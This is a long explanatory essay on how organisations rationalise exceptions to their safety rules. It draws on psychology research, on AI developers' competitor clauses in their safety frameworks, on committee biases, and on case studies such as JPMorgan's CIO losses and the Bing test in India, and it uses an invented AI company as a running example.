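One production leader described a practice much closer to a waiver. Workers occasionally marked parts of their work instructions "not applicable", and the leader had accepted this a few times. The paperwork would have looked complete, even though no committee had met and nobody had written a memo.

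Ziskoven and colleagues conclude that self-interest plays a larger part in safety incidents than people had assumed, and that investigations rarely find it because the process is largely unconscious. The interviews support the first claim only weakly. Most participants talked about other people's mistakes, and the supervisor in the pump case was guessing at the technician's motive the day before the incident review. The first interview question described fading, and said that people rationalise it, before asking for examples. The researchers' definition of self-interest was so broad that it included not wanting to leave colleagues with unfinished work, and few motives would fall outside it. They also suggested that participants' reluctance to discuss their own lapses might mean that fading was more common than the study showed. That may be true, but if admissions and silence both count as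 signs of fading, the interviews can't show that it is rare.

The study also found that people justified a breach before or during the act. The researchers believed this finding was new, but Sykes and Matza had proposed the idea in 1957. Their clearest example was a safety manager who carried two coffees upstairs, although the site's rules required him to hold the handrail. He reasoned that on skiing holidays he climbed stairs in heavy boots with skis in one hand. But he also told the interviewer that he knew he was breaking the rule and could fall, so his awareness of the risk had not faded. A checklist question such as "What could go wrong if we stop here?" might help a committee that has forgotten to consider the risk, but a person who already has a justification needs someone to challenge it.

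### Credit for good behaviour

Researchers have studied the claim that a good record earns an exception. PA Times' *Ethical Decision-Making*, an article for public officials, describes "balancing the ledger" as the belief, possibly subconscious, that good acts make up for bad ones. In a related effect that psychologists call moral licensing, people behave worse after doing something good or merely thinking about their good qualities.

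A good deed may make it easier to do wrong later in two ways. It may act as credit, so that the person knows the later act is wrong but feels entitled to do it. Or it may act as a credential, so that the later act no longer looks wrong. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that participants who were first given a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. Having shown that they weren't sexist, they could presumably see the preference as innocent.

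If the licensing effect is real, the chair of Calder's committee might find it easier to sign this waiver after remembering the dangerous release she blocked last year. Steele's self-affirmation theory predicts that the same memory would help her admit a mistake. Both could be true, since licensing concerns what she does next and self-affirmation concerns how she judges her past actions. A company that regularly praises its own safety record might therefore encourage either honesty or carelessness.

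The evidence for licensing is weak. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, students wrote a story about themselves using either flattering or neutral words and could then give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average and those who used neutral words gave $2.71, but the experiment had only 46 participants. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to replicate the team's findings, with 105, 150 and 940 participants.

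Blanken and two colleagues then combined 91 studies of licensing in 2015 and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, their estimates ranged from about zero to 0.18, depending on the method. The effect is too uncertain to justify redesigning Calder's approval process around it. The committee can still reject the ledger argument, because delaying two launches last year has no bearing on whether the new model has flaws.

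### Reasons that are both convenient and correct

An excuse can suit the person who gives it and still be true, which is the main objection to using these lists. Sykes and Matza said they were interested in what a justification did for the delinquent, and they left open whether it was valid. Researchers also compiled the lists mostly from conduct they already considered wrong, so the lists provide little evidence of how often people give the same reasons for sensible decisions. For example, suppose half of all requests for exceptions are unsound. If 40 of every 50 unsound requests and 30 of every 50 sound ones include the claim that nobody has been harmed, the claim raises the chance that a request is unsound only from 50% to 57%.

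Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, studied rule-breaking without assuming that the rule-breakers were wrong. He followed work shifts at a Dutch coke factory for a month in 1995, then collected 104 questionnaires and 69 interviews in 1998. Employees rated the importance of healthy and safe production at 4.6 out of 5, higher than seven other goals, but they regularly broke safety rules. Mascini judged each kind of violation by how much risk people knew they were taking and how free they were to comply, because judging by the outcome makes an accident look more foreseeable than it was.

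Some workers at the coke factory wanted to save effort. A repairman ground two bolts in a hall with gas pipes, without bringing back the fire extinguishers, while a colleague kept watch. Mascini blames people in such cases because they knew the risk and could have complied. Others broke rules because a superior told them to keep production going. Workers who refused risked sarcasm or worse, and one operator described a manager who climbed onto a fence to fight a fire and then told the operator he had "seen nothing". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists "My boss made me" as a common rationalisation, but at the factory it was sometimes true.

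The most common violations Mascini found were of rules that workers called "impossible" because they thought them too general, far-fetched or even harmful in the circumstances. One repairman said he needed about half an hour to collect a form, extinguishers and other equipment for a weld that took two or three minutes. He thought the fire hose already there was enough. Middle managers usually opposed such shortcuts, but some took them when they did the work themselves. A shipping supervisor always told his staff to turn off the gas before a certain task, but he didn't always do so himself, because he knew the gas would normally stay off for twenty minutes.

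This shows that some managers didn't believe in the risk either, but both groups could have been wrong. Mascini acknowledges this, noting that people tend to see less danger in a task when they control it. The factory's accident rate had also stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety. Jean-Pierre Brun's 1995 study of electricians on high-voltage lines, which Mascini cites, gives a better example of a sensible violation. Managers accused the electricians of recklessness for leaving off some of their protective equipment. But wearing all of it made it harder to see their work and to react quickly if something went wrong, so full compliance could have made the work more dangerous.

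Assuming bad faith can be dangerous too. Mascini recounts a case in which the US transport department wanted truck companies to adopt a new braking system and suspected that they objected only because of the cost. A court struck down the rule because there were clear signs that the new brakes were less reliable than the old ones, so the companies were right about the brakes even if they cared only about money.

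A committee can check the reasons people give instead of guessing at their motives. If Calder's staff say that three shortened tests caused no harm, the committee should recognise that three safe launches are weak evidence. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm, all three would pass safely about 73% of the time. If staff say thirty days is too long, they should have evidence that shorter tests find the same flaws. An appeal to vaccine research is stronger if someone can name the work that an eighteen-day delay would hold up. If everyone says that somebody else decided, the committee needs to find out whether that person saw the outside team's notes.

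The right response to a breach also depends on the true reason for it. Mascini thinks punishment works best against people who break a rule to save effort. When superiors order the breach, removing that pressure makes more sense than punishing the worker. And if the rule is dangerous, enforcing it more strictly can cause the accidents it was meant to prevent.

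## The argument that competitors will proceed anyway

On day twelve, someone at Calder points out that Marlow, an invented rival, has just released a model that scores 60% on the same virus-laboratory test, and that outsiders spent only two days attacking it before release. Another eighteen days of testing at Calder now look pointless. Bandura listed comparison with something worse as a mechanism of moral disengagement, and in a competitive industry there is nearly always a less careful company to point to. But the colleague may also be right that more testing would achieve little, and several AI developers include versions of this argument in their safety frameworks.

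### The case for going ahead

Calder's extra testing protects nobody if a group that wants help making a virus can get it from Marlow's model instead. The delay also loses Calder customers, which leaves it with less money for research, less appeal to staff who want to work on the best models, and less influence with governments. If Marlow gains what Calder loses, the company with the weaker safeguards has more say in how the industry develops, and Calder's restraint could raise the total risk.

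Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief executive also thinks that a careful company near the front can improve its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and he gives no figures.

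The argument also depends on timing, because competitors who proceed anyway often do so later. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Marlow were three months behind, Calder could finish its thirty days of testing and still launch first. The argument therefore applies only if a rival already has the capability or will have it before the restraint ends. It is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a delay of eighteen days.

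### What the frameworks allow

By October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, openly or implicitly, to competitors' models when judging risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, compared the wording.

OpenAI can use its marginal-risk clause only after confirming that a rival has a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also share information to support its claim that its own safeguards are still stronger, and meet the clause's other conditions. The clause does not specify who approves its use, so the decision would presumably follow OpenAI's usual process for safeguard decisions. The planned rewrite of the framework may change the clause's wording.

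The exception in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and required the company to consult governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so the company could have used it on the basis of a forecast. Since rewriting the policy in 2026, Anthropic has presented its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, so it no longer needs an exception to proceed without them.

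The remaining rule governs how Anthropic must justify going ahead. It applies when the company judges that the industry's total risk is high and defends its own decision partly by comparison with other developers. In its Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports alone. If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, a power the Trust does not usually have. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

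Google DeepMind may lower its security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Meta went further and built the comparison into its threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means a rival's release could move Meta's model below the threshold without anyone asking for an exception. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds to existing tools, which may include competitors' models.

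Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators do use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which keeps the standard from falling. Using the least careful developer as the benchmark can lower the standard.

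### When matching a rival adds no risk

To use the argument honestly, Calder would have to show that Marlow's model is as dangerous as its own, that Marlow's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing Calder's safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is hard to show. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Marlow's published score may come from a different test or exaggerate what the model can do. Marlow may also keep some safeguards secret, or use different methods that work equally well. If Calder overestimates Marlow's model or underestimates its safeguards, the mistake will favour an early launch.

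Even if Calder gets both right, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know that Marlow's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both models. A group that already uses Calder's product may never have heard of Marlow, or may lack the hardware to run a model that Marlow offers only as a download. Williams and colleagues think attackers would probably gain from having both, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone.

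The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a flawed model gives dangerous health advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, and most of Calder's subscribers don't subscribe to Marlow. Similarly, if developers might lose control of their systems, each new system with weak safeguards adds to the risk. Marlow's carelessness gives Calder a much better excuse when the danger is a well-informed attacker who needs only one model.

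### Five firms at one per cent

An invented example shows how much depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five firms each release a model with weak safeguards, and each model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Strong safeguards would reduce that chance to zero. Assume also that the models fail independently of one another. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%.

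If five firms launch and each launch carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 4.9%, but each firm adds only about one percentage point. The fifth firm adds 0.96 points to the 3.9% created by the other four. If every firm considers one point acceptable, all five will launch, although a 2% limit for the whole industry would have stopped the third. Competitors also make almost no difference to how much risk one firm prevents by holding back. It prevents 1 point if it is alone in the market and 0.96 points if four rivals have already launched.

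Now suppose the harms are substitutes. There is a 1% chance that a capable group will try to cause a disaster, and it needs only one model with weak safeguards to succeed. The first careless firm creates the whole 1% risk, and the other four add nothing to it. If one of the five then strengthens its safeguards, the risk stays at 1%, because the group can use any of the other four models.

| How the harms relate | Total risk from five careless firms | Risk prevented if one firm holds back | Risk prevented if all five hold back |
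|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.96 points | 4.9 points |
| Half independent, half shared | 3.0% | 0.49 points | 3.0 points |
| Fully shared | 1% | None | 1 point |

In the middle row, each firm has a 0.5% chance of an independent accident, and there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker succeeds using any one of the models. Real models probably fall within this range, but the total could exceed the top row if combining models makes some harms worse.

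When harms are fully shared, each of the five firms can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve nothing, yet together they are responsible for the whole risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable. So the argument can be a good reason for a firm not to act alone, but it also supports seeking an agreement that binds everyone.

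### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways these clauses could erode standards. In the sudden one, a single company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards could fall, but if that developer is very careless, OpenAI could keep its promise and still have weak safeguards.

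In the gradual case, each company weakens its safeguards by an amount it considers harmless, and the next company compares itself with a slightly more dangerous market. If the rule let each release add 10% to the risk from the models already available, eight releases would more than double the total without any company breaking the rule. The increase may go unnoticed because no single body is responsible for adding up the risk.

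Williams and colleagues infer both patterns from the companies' incentives and give no example of a developer that has lowered its safeguards under such a clause. The clauses might also do some good if they make a company publicly explain a decision it would otherwise have made quietly.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

If Calder believes the argument, it should be willing to name the rival system. Outsiders can check a claim that Marlow's current model gave Calder's testers usable instructions in six attempts out of ten, but nobody can check a claim that "others are less careful". To keep its promise of rigorous confirmation, OpenAI would probably need evidence of the first kind, although the clause does not require it to name the rival publicly.

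Calder should also publish an estimate of the risk it is adding. Anthropic's old clause relied on the added risk being "small", and OpenAI's relies on it not being meaningful, but neither company gave a number. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic's clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Published numbers would make this harder, and if all five firms in the example had published theirs, anyone could have worked out the total of 4.9%. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is relatively limited. But it can redact parts of the report, and it doesn't have to express the risk as a number.

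An approver outside the firm would help because Calder's staff both want the launch and write the comparison. Anthropic's Trust partly meets this need, but it is part of the company's governance and relies heavily on analysis by the company's staff. Anthropic must also commission an outside review if it has heavily redacted a report on models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in addition to any review the Trust requests. A regulator would be more independent and could compare claims from several companies.

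The last thing to look for is a duty to restore the safeguard. Calder could let its shorter test lapse after sixty days, or as soon as Marlow fixes its model. Otherwise Calder's standards will fall when its rivals are careless and stay low even after those rivals improve. OpenAI's clause includes no such duty. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall protection, and to delay its own models if necessary. But this promise covers only models at that research threshold, and it applies only if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that the model is safe. One careless company would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

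### A race the companies help to run

Critics object that AI developers treat the race as something that merely happens to them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the comment "you can't do safety from second place". If Calder's launch makes Marlow hurry, Calder can't treat Marlow's haste as fixed when it decides whether to launch, and would also have to count the risk from Marlow's response.

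Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company has more power to improve its rivals but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In reply to Calvin, he listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including strict biological filters, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that the losses were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but not whether the company has slowed the race more than sped it up.

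In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West object to a similar argument about military AI. They say that technologists use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards, and that the resulting systems could have flaws that adversaries exploit, leaving the United States less secure. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union and proposed a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the everyday risks people already accept. His example shows that an absolute limit can hold during intense rivalry. But Khlaaf and Myers West credit such limits to elected representatives and regulators, so the history doesn't show that one company could keep to a limit its competitors ignored.

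Recent events count against the strongest version of the companies' argument, that competition rules out any restraint. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, a real loss, but neither delay shows what a year-long pause would do.

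Despite their difference in tone, both sides accept that competitive pressure is a real problem. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones, but she also says that a company pausing alone will always be at a disadvantage, so she wants common standards that the companies don't write themselves. GovAI considers the collective action problem real and concludes that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. Thezvi thought that a draft bill leaked from the company in 2026 would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, Amodei proposed federal rules that would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and limits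 on the pace of development.

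## Why approval bodies grant exceptions

Marlow's release is one of several arguments in the request to Calder's safety committee. The committee exists so that someone other than the product team decides whether an early launch is acceptable. But the product team usually writes the request and chooses the evidence, and the members have their own shares, colleagues and earlier votes to consider. Psychologists have mostly studied these influences one at a time, often with students. Investigators of accidents and trading losses have seen them all at once in real organisations, where it is much harder to tell which one mattered.

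### Who words the request

The wording of a request can affect whether a committee approves it. Suppose a product team asks a committee to "approve release with eighteen days of enhanced monitoring". It could just as accurately ask the committee to "cancel eighteen days of the testing that finds serious flaws". In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. A replication across 36 samples found a smaller effect in the same direction. A 1982 study found a similar effect among physicians, so expertise doesn't reliably protect a committee from being swayed by wording.

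The person who frames a request can also decide that no request is needed. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said that Altman, the chief executive, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. The jury in that case sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened with the safety board. If Murati is right, nobody asked the board for an exception, so bias among its members played no part.

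### Members with a stake in the answer

Suppose three of the five people on Calder's committee own shares that will rise if the model launches on time. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman examined this kind of conflict in a 2006 article on auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. They argued that most auditors who favour a client don't notice they are doing so, and that deliberate corruption explains only a small part of the problem. The favours also grow slowly. An auditor who lets a doubtful figure pass one year will find it harder to object the next, because she would have to admit she was wrong the first time. Moore and his colleagues called this process moral seduction.

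Experiments support the claim that the bias can be unconscious. Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described one in 2002 in which participants valued a fictional company while playing the auditor of either its buyer or its seller. They earned money if their private estimates came close to those of independent experts. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. Exaggerating cost them money, so they probably believed their own figures.

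Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) found roughly when such a bias enters. Their participants took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, read the same file and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When participants knew their side before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. Most of the bias seems to have come from how people read the file. A committee member who already wants the launch may therefore read the outside team's notes differently from one who doesn't, even if both are trying to be fair. The participants held their roles for less than an hour, though, while real committee members have professional reputations to protect and years to develop loyalties.

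Some AI companies have conflicts of this sort built into their structure. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the for-profit company it is supposed to control. One of the two exceptions is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The overlap gives the other nine a reason to favour the business, but it isn't evidence that any particular decision was biased.

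### Evidence that reassures without informing

Calder's outside team has found no serious flaws in twelve days of testing, and the product team puts this at the top of its request. Suppose the chair thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a serious flaw that thirty days of testing would reveal, and that it was equally likely to turn up on any of those days. Twelve clean days should lower her estimate only to about 20%. If the members believe that outsiders have tested the model and it passed, they will be much more confident than the evidence justifies.

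In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) define probative blindness as safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. An organisation can spend a great deal on safety, do everything on its list and still learn almost nothing. This differs from skipping the work or finding a hazard and doing nothing about it. Rae and Alexander looked for examples in the official inquiries into four accidents.

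The Boeing 787's battery passed through four layers of approval on very little evidence, because each reviewer treated the approval before it as a reason for confidence. In 2006, the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through a single cell to see whether a short circuit would spread, and concluded from that one documented test that it wouldn't. It also scanned every battery for defects, but at too low a resolution to show them. The supplier of the electrical subsystem used the conclusion from the nail test in its risk calculations, Boeing relied on the supplier's analysis, and the American regulator reviewed Boeing's. The final estimate was that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours.

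Information can also be lost on its way to decision-makers. In 2009, the Australian government paid for insulation in private homes, and industry representatives warned officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants. Early drafts of the project plan had mentioned training and workplace safety, but the final risk register did not. Four installers died, two of them by electrocution from metal staples in the foil. At the later inquiry, the consultants and the department each said they had relied on the other's knowledge of the risks.

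Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which they already knew beliefs about safety had played a part, and didn't compare them with projects that did similar safety work without an accident. Their cases therefore can't show how common the problem is or what usually causes it, and Rae and Alexander present their explanations as hypotheses. They do give a committee a useful question to ask about any test: what result would have changed our minds?

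### Who has to prove what

Based on the outside team's evidence, there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw. The committee should refuse if the product team must show that the chance is below 5%, but approve if the testers must show that a flaw is more likely than not. Even when everyone agrees on what the evidence shows, the decision for any estimate between 5% and 50% depends entirely on who has to prove their case. Calder's thirty-day rule puts that burden on the people who want to launch, but a committee that asks the testers "Have you found anything that should stop us?" shifts it to the testers without changing the rule's wording. Managers of the space shuttle *Columbia* shifted the burden in the same way when they asked engineers to prove that a debris strike was dangerous.

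People also demand more of evidence they don't like. In a 1992 study, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students use a paper strip to test their saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news waited longer for a change and were more likely to repeat the test than students who believed it was good news. Repeating a test after a surprising result is sensible, but repeating it only when the result is unwelcome is biased.

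Rae and Alexander found the same pattern in the events leading up to the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed eleven people. Laboratory staff tested the cement for the well four times. The first three tests showed that it was unstable, which people blamed on problems with the tests, and the fourth finished only after the crew had pumped the cement in. The crew then lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check the seal. The pressure should have stayed down, but it kept rising, and the crew decided that fluid outside the pipe was squeezing the pipe. They repeated the test on a smaller pipe and accepted the good reading there, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

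Repeating a test can be enough to make a bad product pass. If unsound cement has a 20% chance of passing a test, it has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. Anyone who allows up to four tests, stops at the first pass and blames the earlier failures on the equipment will therefore approve the cement more often than not.

### The price of a refusal

By day twelve, Calder has booked advertising around a launch date that the committee didn't choose, so a refusal would be expensive. According to the Sun Journal, some members of OpenAI's safety team said they felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Rae and Alexander suggest that many project plans likewise leave no time for a safety test to find a problem.

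People also see the harm from refusing requests more often than the harm from approving them. Suppose Calder's committee receives a hundred requests like this one, each with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and one flaw in ten leads to a public disaster. If the committee refuses them all, further testing will find nothing in about eighty cases, and each time the product team will say the delay was a waste. If it approves them all, about ninety-eight launches will go well. The committee's record will look much better if it approves, even when a couple of disasters do far more harm than a hundred short delays.

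A committee that has already granted an exception may find it even harder to refuse the next one. In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw ran an experiment with 240 business students. Some chose which of two divisions of a company should receive $10 million for research, while others were told that a previous manager had chosen. The students then learned whether the division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Those who had made the first choice themselves and saw it fail gave the same division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9 million. Staw argued that people put more into a failing course of action to show that they were right to begin it. Researchers now call this escalation of commitment.

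A more charitable explanation is possible: a student who had good reasons for choosing a division might think it needed more money because it was struggling. The experiment can't fully exclude this, and it concerned money rather than safety. If the pattern carries over, though, bad news about Calder's last early launch might make the members who approved it more willing to approve another, because refusing would look like admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake. Members who joined later wouldn't have that reason to approve.

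A member of an approval body who objects may face personal consequences. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI dismissed think other safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defends the dismissals, but colleagues who believe the researchers may keep quiet whichever side is right about the reason.

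To explain the committee's silence, it is probably more useful to ask whether Calder's chief executive speaks first than whether the members like each other. In Matie Flowers's 1977 experiment, groups considered more options when the leader encouraged discussion, but the members' closeness made no clear difference. Many people would call the silence groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term from the 1970s for what happens when a close-knit group values agreement so highly that it stops examining alternatives. Janis based the theory on accounts of foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and experiments, including Flowers's, have given it only weak support.

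### When having to give reasons helps

Calder's chair will have to explain the decision in a memo, but this may not make her more careful. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others, and found that it improves thinking only under specific conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn *before* forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and if they don't know what the audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about getting a particular result.

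When people know the views of the person they must answer to, the easiest response is to agree. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger showed this in 1989 by asking people about controversial political questions. Those who expected to justify themselves to someone with known opinions moved towards those opinions, while those who didn't know the other person's opinions considered more sides of the question. People who had to defend a position after committing to it produced more one-sided arguments, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering.

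Timing matters in a similar way when people weigh evidence. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case and gave too much weight to whatever came first. Warning them that they would have to justify their verdict removed this bias, but only if the warning came before they read the evidence. Accountability can also do harm when the evidence is full of irrelevant detail, because people who try harder sometimes use all of it. A sixty-page request might therefore mislead a conscientious member more easily than a lazy one.

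Calder's memo meets few of these conditions. The chair writes it after the vote, for a chief executive who obviously wants to launch. It will probably be a better defence of the decision than the discussion was, and someone who reads it a year later can't tell whether its reasons came before or after the vote.

Some experimental evidence supports judging people on how they decide. When Itamar Simonson and Staw repeated the investment task in 1992, students who expected to be judged on their decision process put less extra money into a failing product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. Outcomes are also a poor guide to the quality of a decision when most bad approvals turn out well.

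### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

The fullest record of a large organisation setting aside its own limits comes from JPMorgan Chase. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. In London it also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio of derivatives, contracts whose value changes with companies' perceived risk of defaulting on their debts. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion in 2012. Compliance Week reported that the Senate's investigation took nine months and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents, including emails and transcripts of phone calls. Much of the evidence therefore dates from before anyone knew the outcome, which makes it better than explanations people gave afterwards.

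According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion in face value during 2011. It ended that year with a gain of roughly $400 million on a bet that some companies would default. In early 2012, the bank wanted the CIO to reduce the capital that regulators required it to hold against the portfolio. Selling would have meant taking losses, so the traders bought positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. By the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion.

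JPMorgan measured the risk in its Chief Investment Office (CIO) in several ways and had set a limit for each. Between January and the end of April 2012, the CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. According to the Senate report, quoted by Common Dreams (2013), JPMorgan routinely told senior managers, risk staff and the traders themselves about the breaches. The national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also knew but raised no concerns at the time, according to Dawn. Nobody ordered a thorough review of the portfolio, and the bank mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

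One of these limits, for example, was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, leaving out the worst few days. The CIO had a limit of $95 million and the whole bank had one of $125 million. In mid-January, the CIO's trades pushed the bank over its limit for four days in a row. Risk staff asked for a temporary increase to $140 million, saying that a better model was nearly ready and would bring down the CIO's figure. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved it. At the end of the month the bank adopted the new model, and the CIO's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which put it well within its limit without selling anything.

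This closely resembles Calder's lawyers deciding that a preview isn't a release. The limit stayed at $95 million but now allowed about twice the risk. Some staff sincerely thought the old model exaggerated the danger, so the change wasn't necessarily dishonest. But the CIO had developed the new model itself and needed it to end a breach. JPMorgan's inquiry later found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

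Staff treated other warnings in much the same way. In February, a measure of how much the portfolio might lose in a very bad year was $6.3 billion. The CIO's senior market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The final loss was about $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, but staff should have investigated the figure. By mid-April, the CIO had exceeded another limit, on its sensitivity to small changes in credit prices, by more than 1,000%. Staff considered that measure out of date and planned to replace it. The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* summarises the traders' approach as asking for a new model instead of changing the trades.

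The traders also changed how they valued the portfolio. The Hill describes a bank spreadsheet from March that put the year's losses at $161 million under the new method, instead of the $593 million the old one would have given. On 10 April the CIO reported an estimated loss of $6 million for the day, then raised the estimate to $400 million ninety minutes later. In 2013, JPMorgan paid about $920 million to settle with regulators in the United States and Britain.

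The approval process failed at every stage. The traders' managers presented a risk problem as a modelling problem, and the people approving a higher limit had been promised an improvement. The alternative to raising a limit was to sell at a loss. Risk staff questioned the alarming figures much harder than the comforting ones. The bank kept excellent records, but the people who received them didn't treat each breach as requiring a decision from them.

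### GPT-4 in India

A committee can also face a breach that has already happened. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. In the account the NZ Herald republished, he said he had heard Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

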